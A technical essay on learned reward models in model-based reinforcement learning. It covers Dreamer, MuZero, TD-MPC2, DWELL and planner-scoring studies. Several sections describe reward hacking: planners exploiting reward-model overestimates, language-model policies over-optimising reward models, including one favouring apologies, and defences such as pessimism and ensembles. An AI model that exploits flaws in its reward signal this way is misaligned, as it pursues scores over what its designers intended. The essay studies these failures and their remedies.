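### The planner selects for errors

The error bounds so far hold whatever the planner does. In practice, the planner makes the errors worse because it compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted return.

Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good, and that the estimates of their returns have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. The planner picks the plan with the largest error in the favourable direction, so on average it overrates its chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations. With 1,000,000 plans, the figure is about 4.9. If each plan is worth 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the best-looking of the 1,000 will seem to be worth about 0.82 on average.

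A thousand is a realistic number, since Havens and colleagues' planner samples 1,000 action sequences, uses the best 100 to choose an action, and plans again after every step. But plans that pass through the same states share the same errors, so 1,000 sampled plans offer fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky error.

In his earlier essay, Millidge described the planner as in effect an adversary of the reward model. He argued that it will often be easier to find a state that the model wrongly scores as high than to solve the task. Sorting by predicted return is enough to cause this, because it brings overestimates to the top.

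Normally distributed errors are a fairly mild case, however. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studies the assumption that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. If true returns and errors have equal variance, half of a plan's apparent advantage is real on average. The plan with the highest predicted return among 1,000 then appears to be about 4.6 standard deviations of true return above the mean, but is really about 2.3 above. The chosen plan returns less than predicted, but searching through more plans still tends to find better ones.

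The planner tends to choose bad plans when its estimates have larger errors in unfamiliar places. Suppose 990 plans stay in parts of the building the robot knows. Each is worth 0.5, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another ten plans lead through unknown rooms and are worth nothing, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.82 among the familiar plans and 1.54 among the other ten. The planner will therefore choose a worthless plan about nine times out of ten, even though only one plan in a hundred is badly estimated.

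The evidence from language models fits this picture better than one in which the errors are independent normal noise of constant size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that when developers optimise a language model against a fixed reward model, the predicted reward almost always rises, while the true reward rises for a while and then often begins to fall. Such noise could explain why the true reward is lower than predicted, but not why it starts to fall.

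### Low error on the data, high regret

Developers normally check a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that low average error on such data does not guarantee low regret.

The radiator example shows why. Suppose the robot spends one moment in 10,000 beside the radiator, and the reward model scores it as 1 although it gives no reward. The model is right everywhere else, including at docks, which work 95% of the time and which it scores as 0.95, so its average error is 0.0001. With a discount of 0.99, the predicted return is 95 for staying at a dock and 100 for staying at the radiator. The robot goes to the radiator and gets nothing, so its regret is 95, the entire return it could have earned.

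Whether a low average error can guarantee low regret depends on whether the error or the training distribution is fixed first. For any average error above zero, there are training distributions in which the radiator is so rare that a model can badly mispredict its reward and still meet that average. If the distribution is fixed first and gives every state some probability, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. When the rarest state makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, an average error below one in a million forces the error at that state below 0.01. By the simulation lemma, the value error is then at most 1 and the regret at most 2, given a perfect world model. But a robot that has to distinguish 10²⁰ cells has at least one cell with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or less, so the same guarantee would need an average error below 10⁻²², which no amount of testing could confirm.

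The effect of a reward error on a plan depends on how much more often the plan visits the affected state than the data did. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the largest such ratio *κ* and use it to turn bounds on error over the data into bounds on error along plans. They mostly treat the reward as known and study errors in the world model, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards, so the average error along a plan is at most *κ* times the average error on the data. For a robot that stays next to the radiator, *κ* is 10,000, so an average error of 0.0001 on the data allows an average error of up to 1 along the plan.

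### What designers can do about it

One remedy is *pessimism*, in which the planner subtracts from each plan's predicted return an amount *u* that reflects the prediction's uncertainty. If *u* is always at least as large as the prediction error, the corrected score never exceeds the true return. The best plan's corrected score is at most 2*u* below its true return, and the chosen plan's score is at least as high. The chosen plan's true return is therefore below the best plan's by at most twice the best plan's *u*, however inaccurate the predictions for the other plans are. In the example of the ten unknown routes, subtracting one standard deviation reduces how often the planner chooses a worthless plan from about 90% to 35%, and subtracting two reduces it to about 4%.

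The drawback of pessimistic planning is that the robot stays with what it knows. If one of the unknown rooms contains an excellent dock, the robot will probably never find it.

Pessimism also requires a measure of uncertainty, which commonly comes from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that differ in their starting parameters or training data. Where the models disagree, the prediction is uncertain. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical defence against over-optimisation.

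The white radiator example shows when disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an error. The data determine only the sum of the weights for whiteness and contacts, and gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes their difference. If one model starts out favouring whiteness and another favours contacts, they may end up scoring the radiator at 0.9 and 0.2, and their disagreement warns the planner. If all the models start with both weights at zero, they all score it at 0.5 and the ensemble detects nothing. An ensemble also doesn't help with mistakes that come from the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the data favour apologies, ten models trained on those data will probably all learn to favour them too.

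Designers can also limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the data. Capping *κ* limits the error directly. If no plan visits any state more than ten times as often as the data did, its average error is at most ten times the average error on the data. But designers more often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy has made the things it does. This gives much weaker protection against rare errors. If the robot goes from spending one moment in 10,000 beside the radiator to spending half its life there, the divergence is only 3.9 (in natural logarithms).

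The most direct remedy is to collect new rewards in the places where the planner sends the agent. The robot drives to the radiator, receives no reward, and adds that result to its data. Dann and colleagues apply this idea to world models. They train a second policy whose reward is the model's error, so that it learns to visit the places where the model is most wrong, and they retrain the model on the data it collects. They prove that the most error such a policy can collect, times a constant, is an upper bound on the gap between predicted and true value for every policy. In a controlled two-dimensional test, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

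The new data for a reward model have to be true rewards. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* takes the policy's internal states as input, so it adapts as the policy changes. This may help detect when the policy is exploiting the reward model, but it does not replace getting new rewards from a person.

New rewards also correct overestimates more reliably than underestimates, because the planner visits places the model overrates and avoids places it underrates. An underestimate can therefore last forever. Millidge describes an agent that starts out badly and gets so little reward that its model learns to predict low reward everywhere, so it never tries the actions that would have worked. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore at random some of the time. Some overestimates, however, are too dangerous to test by experience, such as a high predicted reward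 for the bottom of a stairwell.

### Would a planner that exploits errors become incoherent?

Millidge drew a hopeful conclusion from this. If the planner exploits the reward model's errors, he argued, its plans will be fitted to noise, so the agent will act incoherently rather than pursue a consistent alien goal. How well the reward model generalises would then limit how much the agent can optimise.

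A reader of the essay objected that optimal decisions are coherent for *any* utility function, including a broken one, so the agent would competently pursue something nobody intended. For example, the function might come to depend on the sensor readings themselves instead of on what causes them, and an ideal agent could still maximise it consistently. The reader conceded that a sufficiently discontinuous function might produce the erratic behaviour Millidge had in mind.

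If the reward model is fixed and the planner finds the optimum, errors in the predicted reward *R̂* do not make the agent's values or plans inconsistent. The Bellman equation has a solution for any bounded reward function, and the best policy under *R̂* is as consistent as the best policy under the true reward. For example, a robot that wrongly predicts more reward at the radiator than at any dock will keep preferring the radiator and will plan sensible routes to it.

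Millidge does have a point about real planners, which search imperfectly through imagined states. Suppose the high score belongs to a latent state that the world model can produce but no real situation does. The robot heads towards it, but on arrival it computes its latent state from an actual picture and the score is low. Its next search finds another such state in the opposite direction. The reward model still ranks outcomes exactly as before, so the robot isn't choosing between them inconsistently. It looks confused because its world model keeps predicting outcomes that don't exist.

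The dispute is therefore about whether the errors persist in the real world. They did in the case of the apologies, which are a feature of actual text that a policy can produce every time. In the same work, the policy's internal states differed clearly between eight responses that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. The sample is tiny, but the difference looks more like a consistent pattern than noise.

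Millidge is right that errors in predicted reward limit how much *true* reward an agent can get by planning harder. But they don't limit how effectively it can pursue predicted reward, which is dangerous if the prediction stays wrong in the same way. Continued learning helps because each visit to the radiator lowers the reward the robot predicts there, whereas a robot that has stopped learning will stay until its battery is flat.

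## Simulated agents: learning a reward model inside a world model

Agents of the *Dreamer* family learn to act almost entirely from predicted rewards. A Dreamer agent trains a reward model on its real experience, uses it to score states it only imagines, and uses the scores to improve its policy. This can work only if the reward model is accurate enough on imagined states, so the agents' results are evidence about how well reward models generalise. Danijar Hafner and colleagues have published four versions since 2019.

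### One cycle of a Dreamer agent

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, DreamerV3. If DreamerV3 controlled the charging robot, it would repeat the following cycle.

**Encode.** A recurrent network carries a memory from one moment to the next. An encoder combines this memory with the new picture and outputs a set of discrete codes. The memory and the codes together form the latent state *z*.

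**Train the world model and the reward head.** The agent draws sequences from its stored experience. From each *z*, a decoder reconstructs the observation *x*, the reward head predicts the reward *r*, and another small network predicts *c*, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The world model also has to predict the codes from the memory alone, without the new picture. The loss for one moment is

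*L* = −ln *p*(*x* | *z*) − ln *p*(*r* | *z*) − ln *p*(*c* | *z*) + max(1, *D*₁) + 0.1 × max(1, *D*₂).

Each of the first three terms is small if the model gave a high probability to what happened. *D*₁ and *D*₂ both equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the codes given the picture and the world model's prediction without it. But *D*₁ trains only the prediction, while *D*₂ trains only the encoder, at a tenth of the strength, to produce codes that are easier to predict. An encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by ignoring the picture, so neither term has any effect when the divergence is below 1.

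The reward therefore helps to shape the latent state, but it is only one number, while a picture contains 12,288. A detail that matters for reward can get lost, as with the small light on the dock. *HarmonyDream* (2023) adjusts the balance between the losses during training and reports a large improvement for DreamerV3 in the video game Minecraft. DreamerPro, a related agent, multiplies the reward loss by 1,000.

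Starting from stored states, the policy picks actions, the world model predicts the next latent states, and the reward head scores them. For each update, the first Dreamer drew 50 sequences of 50 steps and imagined 15 steps ahead from each of those 2,500 states. It made 100 updates for each new episode of 1,000 real steps, which comes to about 3,750 imagined rewards per real step.

**Train the value function and the policy.** DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps ahead, but with its discount of 0.997, rewards several hundred steps away still matter. The value function has to account for those. Its training target at step *t* is

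*G*ₜ = *r̂*ₜ + *γ*[(1 − *λ*)*V*(*z*ₜ₊₁) + *λG*ₜ₊₁],

where *r̂*ₜ is the predicted reward and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 (0.95 in the first Dreamer). A high *λ* gives more weight to the rewards predicted later in the rollout and less to the value function's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, *G* is simply the value function's output. DreamerV3 also multiplies the bracket by its prediction of *c*, so that nothing counts after an episode ends.

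DreamerV3 then makes an action more likely if its *G*ₜ was higher than *V*(*z*ₜ) and less likely if it was lower, with a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The first Dreamer instead backpropagated the gradient of the predicted return through the reward head and the world model to the actions. A reward head with accurate outputs but gradients near zero would have given it little information about how to improve those actions.

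The robot samples an action from its policy, without looking ahead, and stores the observation, the action and the true reward. True rewards enter the cycle only at this step, and they come from places the robot's own predictions led it to.

### A rollout worked through

Suppose the robot imagines three steps towards a dock. The reward head predicts 0, 0 and 1, the value function gives the state after that a value of 5, and the discount is 0.9. The rollout scores

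0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 = 0.81 + 3.645 = 4.455.

A planner would choose this plan over a rival worth 4.0. If the reward head fails to recognise the dock and predicts a reward of 0 for the third step, the plan's score drops to 3.645 and the planner chooses the rival instead.

The same error harms Dreamer during training, even though Dreamer doesn't compare plans when it acts. Suppose the policy chooses each plan half the time, and *V* at the start is the average of the two scores. The dock plan scores 0.23 above average if the predictions are correct, so the policy learns to choose it more often. When the reward model misses the reward, the plan scores 0.18 below average and the policy learns to avoid the dock.

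An accurate value function would help little. With the right values for the states in between (4.95 and 5.5), the target with *λ* = 0.95 would be only 3.72. In practice the value function wouldn't stay accurate, because it learns from the same predicted rewards. DreamerV3 partly guards against this by also training the value function on stored sequences with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined sequences. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

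The final value makes up 82% of the correct score. If the value function underestimated that last state by an eighth, the dock plan would also lose, even if every reward were predicted correctly.

### Rewards of very different sizes

Hafner and colleagues wanted one set of training settings to work everywhere, from games that give one point at a time to games that give thousands. Squared error suits this poorly because missing a reward of 1,000 produces a million times the loss of missing a reward of 1, and such large errors can make training diverge.

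DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) ln(|*x*| + 1).

Symlog leaves small numbers almost unchanged (0.1 becomes 0.095) but turns 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. Unlike a plain logarithm, it also works for zero and negative rewards. The inverse function, symexp, turns a prediction back into a reward.

Compression alone gives the wrong average when rewards are random. If a dock gives a reward of 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, the true average is 500. A network trained with squared error on the compressed rewards learns their average, 3.45, which symexp turns into a reward of about 31.

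For rewards and values, DreamerV3 therefore uses a second method, *two-hot* encoding. The reward head outputs a probability for each of a set of fixed values, called bins, which are close together near zero and far apart for large numbers. If neighbouring bins are at 402 and 1,096, a reward of 1,000 becomes a target of 0.14 on the first and 0.86 on the second, because their average with those weights is 1,000. The loss is −Σ *qᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the target for bin *i* and *pᵢ* is the predicted probability. The agent's prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For the unreliable dock, the head learns to put half its probability on the bin at zero and split the rest between the other two in the same proportions as before, which gives the correct expected reward of 500.

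The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a reward of 1,000 doesn't cause a larger update than a reward of 1. (One passage of the Nature paper says that the reward head uses squared error on compressed rewards, but its later and more detailed account says two-hot.)

A network with random initial weights may predict large rewards that don't exist. Hafner and colleagues found that this delayed learning, so DreamerV3 initially sets the last layers of the reward head and value function to zero, which makes both predict zero at the start of training.

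### What shapes the latent state

Dreamer's latent state has to contain enough information to reconstruct the input image. Other agents keep only what they need to predict reward or value, and they differ in their training signals.

| Agent | What shapes the latent state | How it uses predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Observation, reward, next latent state | Trains a policy and a value function in imagination |
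| Latent reward prediction model | Reward over several steps | Compares sampled action sequences before every action |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Searches a tree of possible actions |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Compares short action sequences and adds the value at the end |

Havens and colleagues proved their planning guarantee for the latent reward prediction model, an agent that has no decoder and learns only by predicting rewards.

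Havens and colleagues tested a model trained to predict reward by showing an agent several pendulums at once and rewarding it for swinging up only one of them. The others moved at random. After 20,000 steps of random experience, the reward-trained model scored −138 with one pendulum and −185 with fifteen, where scores nearer zero are better. A model trained to predict the whole state also scored −138 with one pendulum, but fell to −452 with two and −922 with fifteen.

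The test favoured the reward-trained model, however, because every latent state had three dimensions. One pendulum takes three numbers to describe and fifteen take 45, so the other model had to predict far more than its latent state could hold. The result shows that reward can teach an agent what to ignore when its latent state is too small to hold everything, but not that predicting everything does harm when the latent state is large enough.

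In another test, the agent learned to balance a single pendulum from pairs of black-and-white images, although its model predicted that the pendulum would keep swinging. Havens and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to its random training data. The agent replanned after every action, so it could still balance the pendulum with a model that was wrong about the more distant future.

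MuZero learns to predict value and policy as well as reward. In training, it runs a few recorded actions through its world model. At each step, it compares its predicted reward with the reward received, its predicted value with an estimate of the later return, and its predicted policy with the policy its search produced. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given their rules.

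Value targets are more informative than reward targets when rewards are rare. A corridor eight steps from a dock and a corridor with no dock nearby both have a reward of 0, but the first has a value of 0.43. An agent must therefore distinguish the two to predict value accurately. Until it finds its first dock, though, both value targets are 0, so it can't learn the difference from them.

The principle behind MuZero is *value equivalence*, which means that a model need only be right about what affects values. More precisely, a model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if

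*R̂*(*z*) + *γ* Σ *P̂*(*z′* | *z*)*V*(*z′*) = *R*(*z*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*z′* | *z*)*V*(*z′*)

for every policy and every value function *V* in the set. The left side uses the model's rewards and transition probabilities, and the right side the true ones. A value-equivalent model of the office can leave out the carpet, since no value depends on it.

The definition allows a model's errors to cancel out. Suppose the true reward is 1 and the next state is worth 5, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that predicts no reward but a next state worth 6.11 also gives about 5.5. The model is then equivalent to the true environment for that one value function, although its reward is wrong. Such errors are less likely in MuZero because it also trains its reward predictions directly.

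TD-MPC2 lies between MuZero and Dreamer. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, names TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 as the two leading world-model approaches. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, but it learns to predict its own next latent state, so it can learn even where there is no reward. Because it compares action sequences before it acts, a missed reward can change its next action, as in the worked rollout.

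### Removing one training signal at a time

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. Hafner and colleagues ran one on the first Dreamer by training three versions that differed in what the latent state had to predict besides reward. They used simulated control tasks with image inputs, such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. The version that reconstructed images did best on most tasks. A *contrastive* version, which had to pick out the latent state that belonged to a given image, solved about half the tasks. The version that predicted only rewards was not good enough, though Hafner and colleagues thought it might succeed with more experience.

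*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports a different test, run on DreamerV3 across 14 varied tasks. In one version, the reward head still learned to predict rewards from the latent state, but the reward and value predictions could not influence what that state contained. In another, reconstruction could not influence it. DreamerV3's average performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

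This is directly relevant to Millidge's first premise, that an agent learns its latent state by modelling its senses rather than by predicting reward. For these tasks, a latent state learned this way contained most of what the reward head needed. But an average over 14 tasks can hide exceptions, and a task whose reward depends on four pixels could well be one.

This is compatible with the pendulum experiment, where reward alone was enough, because the two settings differ. The pendulum gives an informative reward at almost every moment, and in the main experiment the agent received angles and speeds instead of pictures. Several of Dreamer's tasks give no reward until the agent nearly succeeds. An agent that has only received zeros can predict them perfectly from a latent state that contains no information. Havens and colleagues name sparse rewards as a case they still had to study.

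Removing the value function hurts performance for another reason. Without it, the first Dreamer optimised only the rewards within its rollout and ignored later ones. It could still walk, which mostly requires reacting to the present, but it failed at tasks where the reward comes late. With rollouts of 20 steps, the full agent beat both this version and a planner without a value function on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

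None of these experiments removed the reward head, because the agent could not learn its task in imagination without predicted rewards. They measured success at the task, not the accuracy of predicted rewards, so a version may have done worse either because its reward head was less accurate or because its world model predicted the wrong states.

### When real rewards are hard to get

An agent that can still explore can seek out the rewards it is unsure about. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) gave Dreamer an ensemble whose members each had their own transition model, reward head and value function. During exploration, the agent added a multiple of the members' disagreement to the predicted return, the reverse of the pessimism described earlier.

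In one test, the agent started in an enclosure with a narrow exit and never received any reward. The optimistic agent escaped more often than Dreamer or the same ensemble without the bonus, although each agent ran with only three random seeds. On control tasks with sparse or hard-to-find rewards, the optimistic agent learned on average over 30% more efficiently than the agents it was compared with.

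*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. The agent learned inside its world model and never acted in the game during training. According to the abstract, the world model took most of its knowledge from videos without a record of the players' actions, and needed only a small amount of data to learn what actions do.

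This is a harder test of generalisation than the earlier Dreamers faced, because if the reward head overrates an imagined state, the agent cannot visit that state to check. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds, so its predictions were accurate enough along at least some of the routes its policy chose, but the result doesn't show how often they failed on others.

In October 2026, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, applied the same idea to a *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images. Their agent, DWELL, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model's original weights stay fixed, and two small sets of added weights turn it into a world model and a policy.

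DWELL's reward head trains on predicted states. The world model starts from a state based on a real observation and predicts a varying number of steps ahead along the recorded actions. The reward head is trained to match the reward the agent received at that later step. Its training therefore includes states that have already drifted, like those it will score in imagination.

Before any training in imagination, the value function learns from real returns while the policy and the world model stay fixed. Without this step, an untrained value function would supply most of a short rollout's score. In the worked example, the value function's share is 82%. Li and colleagues' main ablations don't isolate this step, so its contribution remains unclear.

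Li and colleagues tested what happens when the world model stops learning. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, an agent with a frozen world model kept up with the full agent at first, then stopped improving while the full agent continued to get better. They attribute this to the changing policy, which takes the agent to states unlike those in the early data.

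### Compared with agents that have no world model

Whether imagined rewards are useful depends on how well an agent can do without them. The first Dreamer averaged 823 out of a possible 1,000 points on 20 control tasks after 5 million steps. D4PG, the strongest agent without a world model at the time, averaged 786 on 18 of those tasks after 100 million steps. Dreamer averaged 814 on the same 18.

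D4PG scored higher on 12 of the 18 tasks, often by a small margin. Dreamer's lead comes from large gains on a few tasks, such as swinging up a pole with sparse rewards, where it scored 812 against D4PG's 482. Dreamer's clearest advantage is that it needed a twentieth as much experience as D4PG.

The same pattern appears in most of the other comparisons, though not in all of them:

| Tasks | With a world model | Without a world model | How much more experience the latter used |
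|---|---|---|---|
| 18 control tasks from images | Dreamer: 814 | D4PG: 786 | 20 times |
| One rewarded pendulum among 15 | Havens and colleagues: −185 | SAC: −158 | 50 times |
| Simulated running cheetah | Havens and colleagues: 503 | SAC: similar | 6 times |
| 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms | DreamerV3: higher | IMPALA and R2D2+: lower | 10 times |
| 16 games with randomised levels | DreamerV3: equal | PPG: equal | The same |

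Hafner and colleagues point out that the designers of IMPALA and R2D2+ were not aiming for data efficiency, so the factor of ten probably overstates the gain. However, a well-tuned agent without a world model did just as well on the randomised games, which matters here because their levels are designed to test generalisation.

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, with few rewards along the way. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. Several of the comparison agents got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break, as earlier researchers had done. Even so, 100 million steps correspond to about 58 days of play, while an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

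These comparisons overstate what imagined reward contributes by itself, since Dreamer also has a latent state trained on images and several techniques for stable learning. An earlier agent, PlaNet, helps separate these contributions because it has the same world model and reward head as the first Dreamer but plans before each action and has no value function. After the same 5 million steps, PlaNet averaged 333, less than half of Dreamer's score. Hafner and colleagues had PlaNet repeat each action the same number of times in every task instead of tuning that number for each task, which may have lowered its score. Still, a good reward head is not enough if the agent adds up predicted rewards over only a short horizon.

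Li and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. DWELL and its rivals start from the same vision-language model and get the same amount of real interaction. One rival, PPO, is also the algorithm that DWELL uses to train its policy in imagination. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed:

| | DWELL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
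| Household tasks | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Navigation | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Li and colleagues report inconsistent results on a fifth set of tasks, which involve handling objects. They give DWELL an average of 0.28, but its four component scores average 0.21. They also write that GRPO did slightly better, although its average is only 0.17. Using 0.21 lowers DWELL's overall average from 0.38 to 0.36, still ahead of GRPO's 0.28 and PPO's 0.18. DWELL also learns from a separate, pretrained video model, so imagination may not account for its whole lead.

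GRPO's large win at navigation fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the current picture often already shows which way to go, in which case imagining the next few states adds little. In Sokoban, by contrast, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and an agent that can predict this doesn't have to learn it by losing a game.

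## Simulated agents: tests that isolate the reward model

An agent's score on a task does not show whether its world model or its reward model is at fault. To find out, researchers can replace one model and keep the other, or compare each model's predictions with what happened.

### Reward heads that miss rare rewards

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the true ones. Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, gives a reward of 1 the first time a player reaches each of 22 achievements, and the reward head missed most of these rewards. On a simulated desk, a robot arm had to complete three jobs in order. The head didn't reliably predict the reward for the second job, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In an earthmoving task, the head missed the reward for tipping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped them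 outside it.

Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to timing, since the picture just before a block touches a bin looks almost the same as the picture just after. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 10 and the head predicts it at step 11. The squared error is 2, one for the miss and one for the false alarm, whereas a head that always predicts 0 has an error of only 1. If the head can narrow the moment down to ten equally likely steps, its best prediction is 0.1 at each, which adds up to the correct total. But this lowers the expected error only from 1 to 0.9, so training favours it weakly. With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is 0 at every step, and agents trained that way did much worse on the desk.

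*DreamSmooth* addresses this problem by spreading each true reward over the neighbouring steps before training, while keeping the total the same. If the smoothed reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps, a prediction one step late has about 5% of the squared error of predicting nothing, compared with 200% without smoothing.

A reward head trained on smoothed rewards did better on 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached. On the desk, earthmoving and robot-hand tasks, the agents also learned faster and ended up performing better. Making the reward head larger had almost no effect, and showing it the rare rewards more often helped less than smoothing. So neither network size nor a scarcity of examples fully explains why the head misses rewards. However, Lee and colleagues ran only three seeds per method and did not freeze the world model. An agent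 that predicts more of the rewards also collects different experience, and its world model learns from that too.

In Crafter, agents trained with the bell curve did worse than plain DreamerV3, even though their reward head detected more of the rewards. A bell curve places part of each reward before the event, so the head has to predict the event in advance. Lee and colleagues found more false alarms with this kind of smoothing and suspect that they misled the policy. That would fit the theory, since a policy trained on predicted rewards learns to trigger false alarms, just as a planner picks actions whose rewards are overestimated.

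DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft, which shows that a reward head can sometimes learn to predict rare rewards. Studies from 2026 have also found that planners can be misled by scores that change at every step, where the problem isn't the timing of a rare event.

### Replacing only the planner's score

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, kept a world model fixed and changed how the planner scored its predictions. The setting was TwoRoom, a flat simulated arena divided by a wall with a door. The agent gets a picture of where it is and a picture of where it should go. Its world model, LeWorldModel, turns each picture into a latent state of 192 numbers and learns to predict the next state without rewards.

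The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It imagines 25 steps of the simulation and scores each sequence by

‖*ẑ*_T − *z*_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the last imagined state and the latent state of the goal picture. A smaller distance is better. The score does the job of a reward model, although the designers chose it instead of learning it from rewards.

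With goals 25 steps away, the agent succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts. With goals 100 steps away, it succeeded in 13.

Drift in the world model's predictions was an obvious possible cause, so Singh ran the model forward along recorded actions and compared its predictions with the latent states of the real pictures. After 25 steps, the planner's horizon, the error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. After 75 steps it was only 19%.

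The score was much worse, with a correlation of only 0.426 with true distance across 7,140 pairs of positions. Latent distance averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart. It hardly rose after that, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly. A planner far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began.

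The latent state did contain the agent's position. A linear regression fitted to 350 positions predicted 150 others with an *R*² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units. So Singh built a new score from the distance between the decoded positions. He also trained a small network to predict how many steps lie between two pictures, using recorded episodes but no positions. The first three columns of figures are for Singh's *checkpoint* (saved set of trained weights), and the last is for the one released by LeWorldModel's makers.

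| Score | Correlation with true distance | Extra cost if the wall is in between | Distant goals reached | Same, released checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | +24% | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's checkpoint, changing only the score raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%. The score that worked best was not the one that tracked straight-line distance most closely. Two points on either side of the wall can be close together but a long walk apart, and only the learned score reflects this. Straight-line distance would mislead the charging robot in the same way if a dock were behind a wall.

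Singh worked alone and tested one simple environment, with 50 attempts per comparison and one training seed per checkpoint. He also suggests that selecting world models for accurate prediction selects against good planning, but his evidence for this is weak. Under the original score, the checkpoint with the largest one-step error planned best, reaching 80% of distant goals. But the released checkpoint had a larger error than Singh's own and planned worse.

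### Training on real states, scoring imagined ones

The learned score did much worse on the released checkpoint, reaching 34% against 70% for the simple linear score. Singh attributes this to having trained the network on pairs of real pictures, whereas the planner gives it one imagined state and one real goal.

On Singh's own checkpoint, the network's error was nearly the same on real states (12.5 steps) as on imagined ones (12.9). On the released checkpoint, whose world model is less accurate, the error was 74% higher on imagined states (18.0 steps) than on real ones (10.4). Singh then retrained the network on both kinds of state, which reduced the error to 7.4 steps on real states and 8.2 on imagined ones, a gap of 11%. However, the agent using this retrained network's score reached only 34% of the distant goals.

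The measured gap can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained score had a smaller average error on imagined states than the score that reached 98% on the other checkpoint. Singh thinks the network still extrapolates badly once imagined states drift away from real ones, and that a linear function degrades more gradually.

The planner's search may add to the problem. Singh generated his imagined training states by rolling out recorded actions, but the planner scores 9,000 action sequences of its own for each plan and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It can therefore find errors that recorded actions never lead to, though Singh did not test this. DWELL's reward head also trains on states predicted along recorded actions, so it may have the same problem when its policy tries new actions.

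### Scoring what really happened

The opposite test keeps the score and gives it perfect predictions. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (October 2026) returned a simulator to the same starting state 300 times and ran a different action sequence each time. They scored each sequence once on the outcome the world model predicted and once on the latent state of the real outcome. They then compared both rankings with how close each sequence physically came to the goal. A rank correlation of 1 means the score put all 300 sequences in the right order.

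Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones raised the correlation for LeWorldModel from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, which involves pushing an object into place. Much of the problem on these two tasks therefore came from the predictions. On Cube, where the agent has to move a block, the correlation was close to zero with both predicted and real outcomes. It also failed to recover on Cube for four other kinds of world model. Better predictions could not have helped on that task, because the problem was in either the latent state or the score.

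Min and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. Using real outcomes improved its ranking of the candidates, but did not clearly improve the quality of the 30 it ranked highest. This somewhat weakens Singh's claim that prediction did not limit performance there, although the two studies used different tests.

A model can have low prediction error and still plan badly. When LeWorldModel is trained without the term that keeps its latent states spread out, the encoder gives almost every picture the same latent state, which is easy to predict. Min and colleagues report that prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, while success fell on every task.

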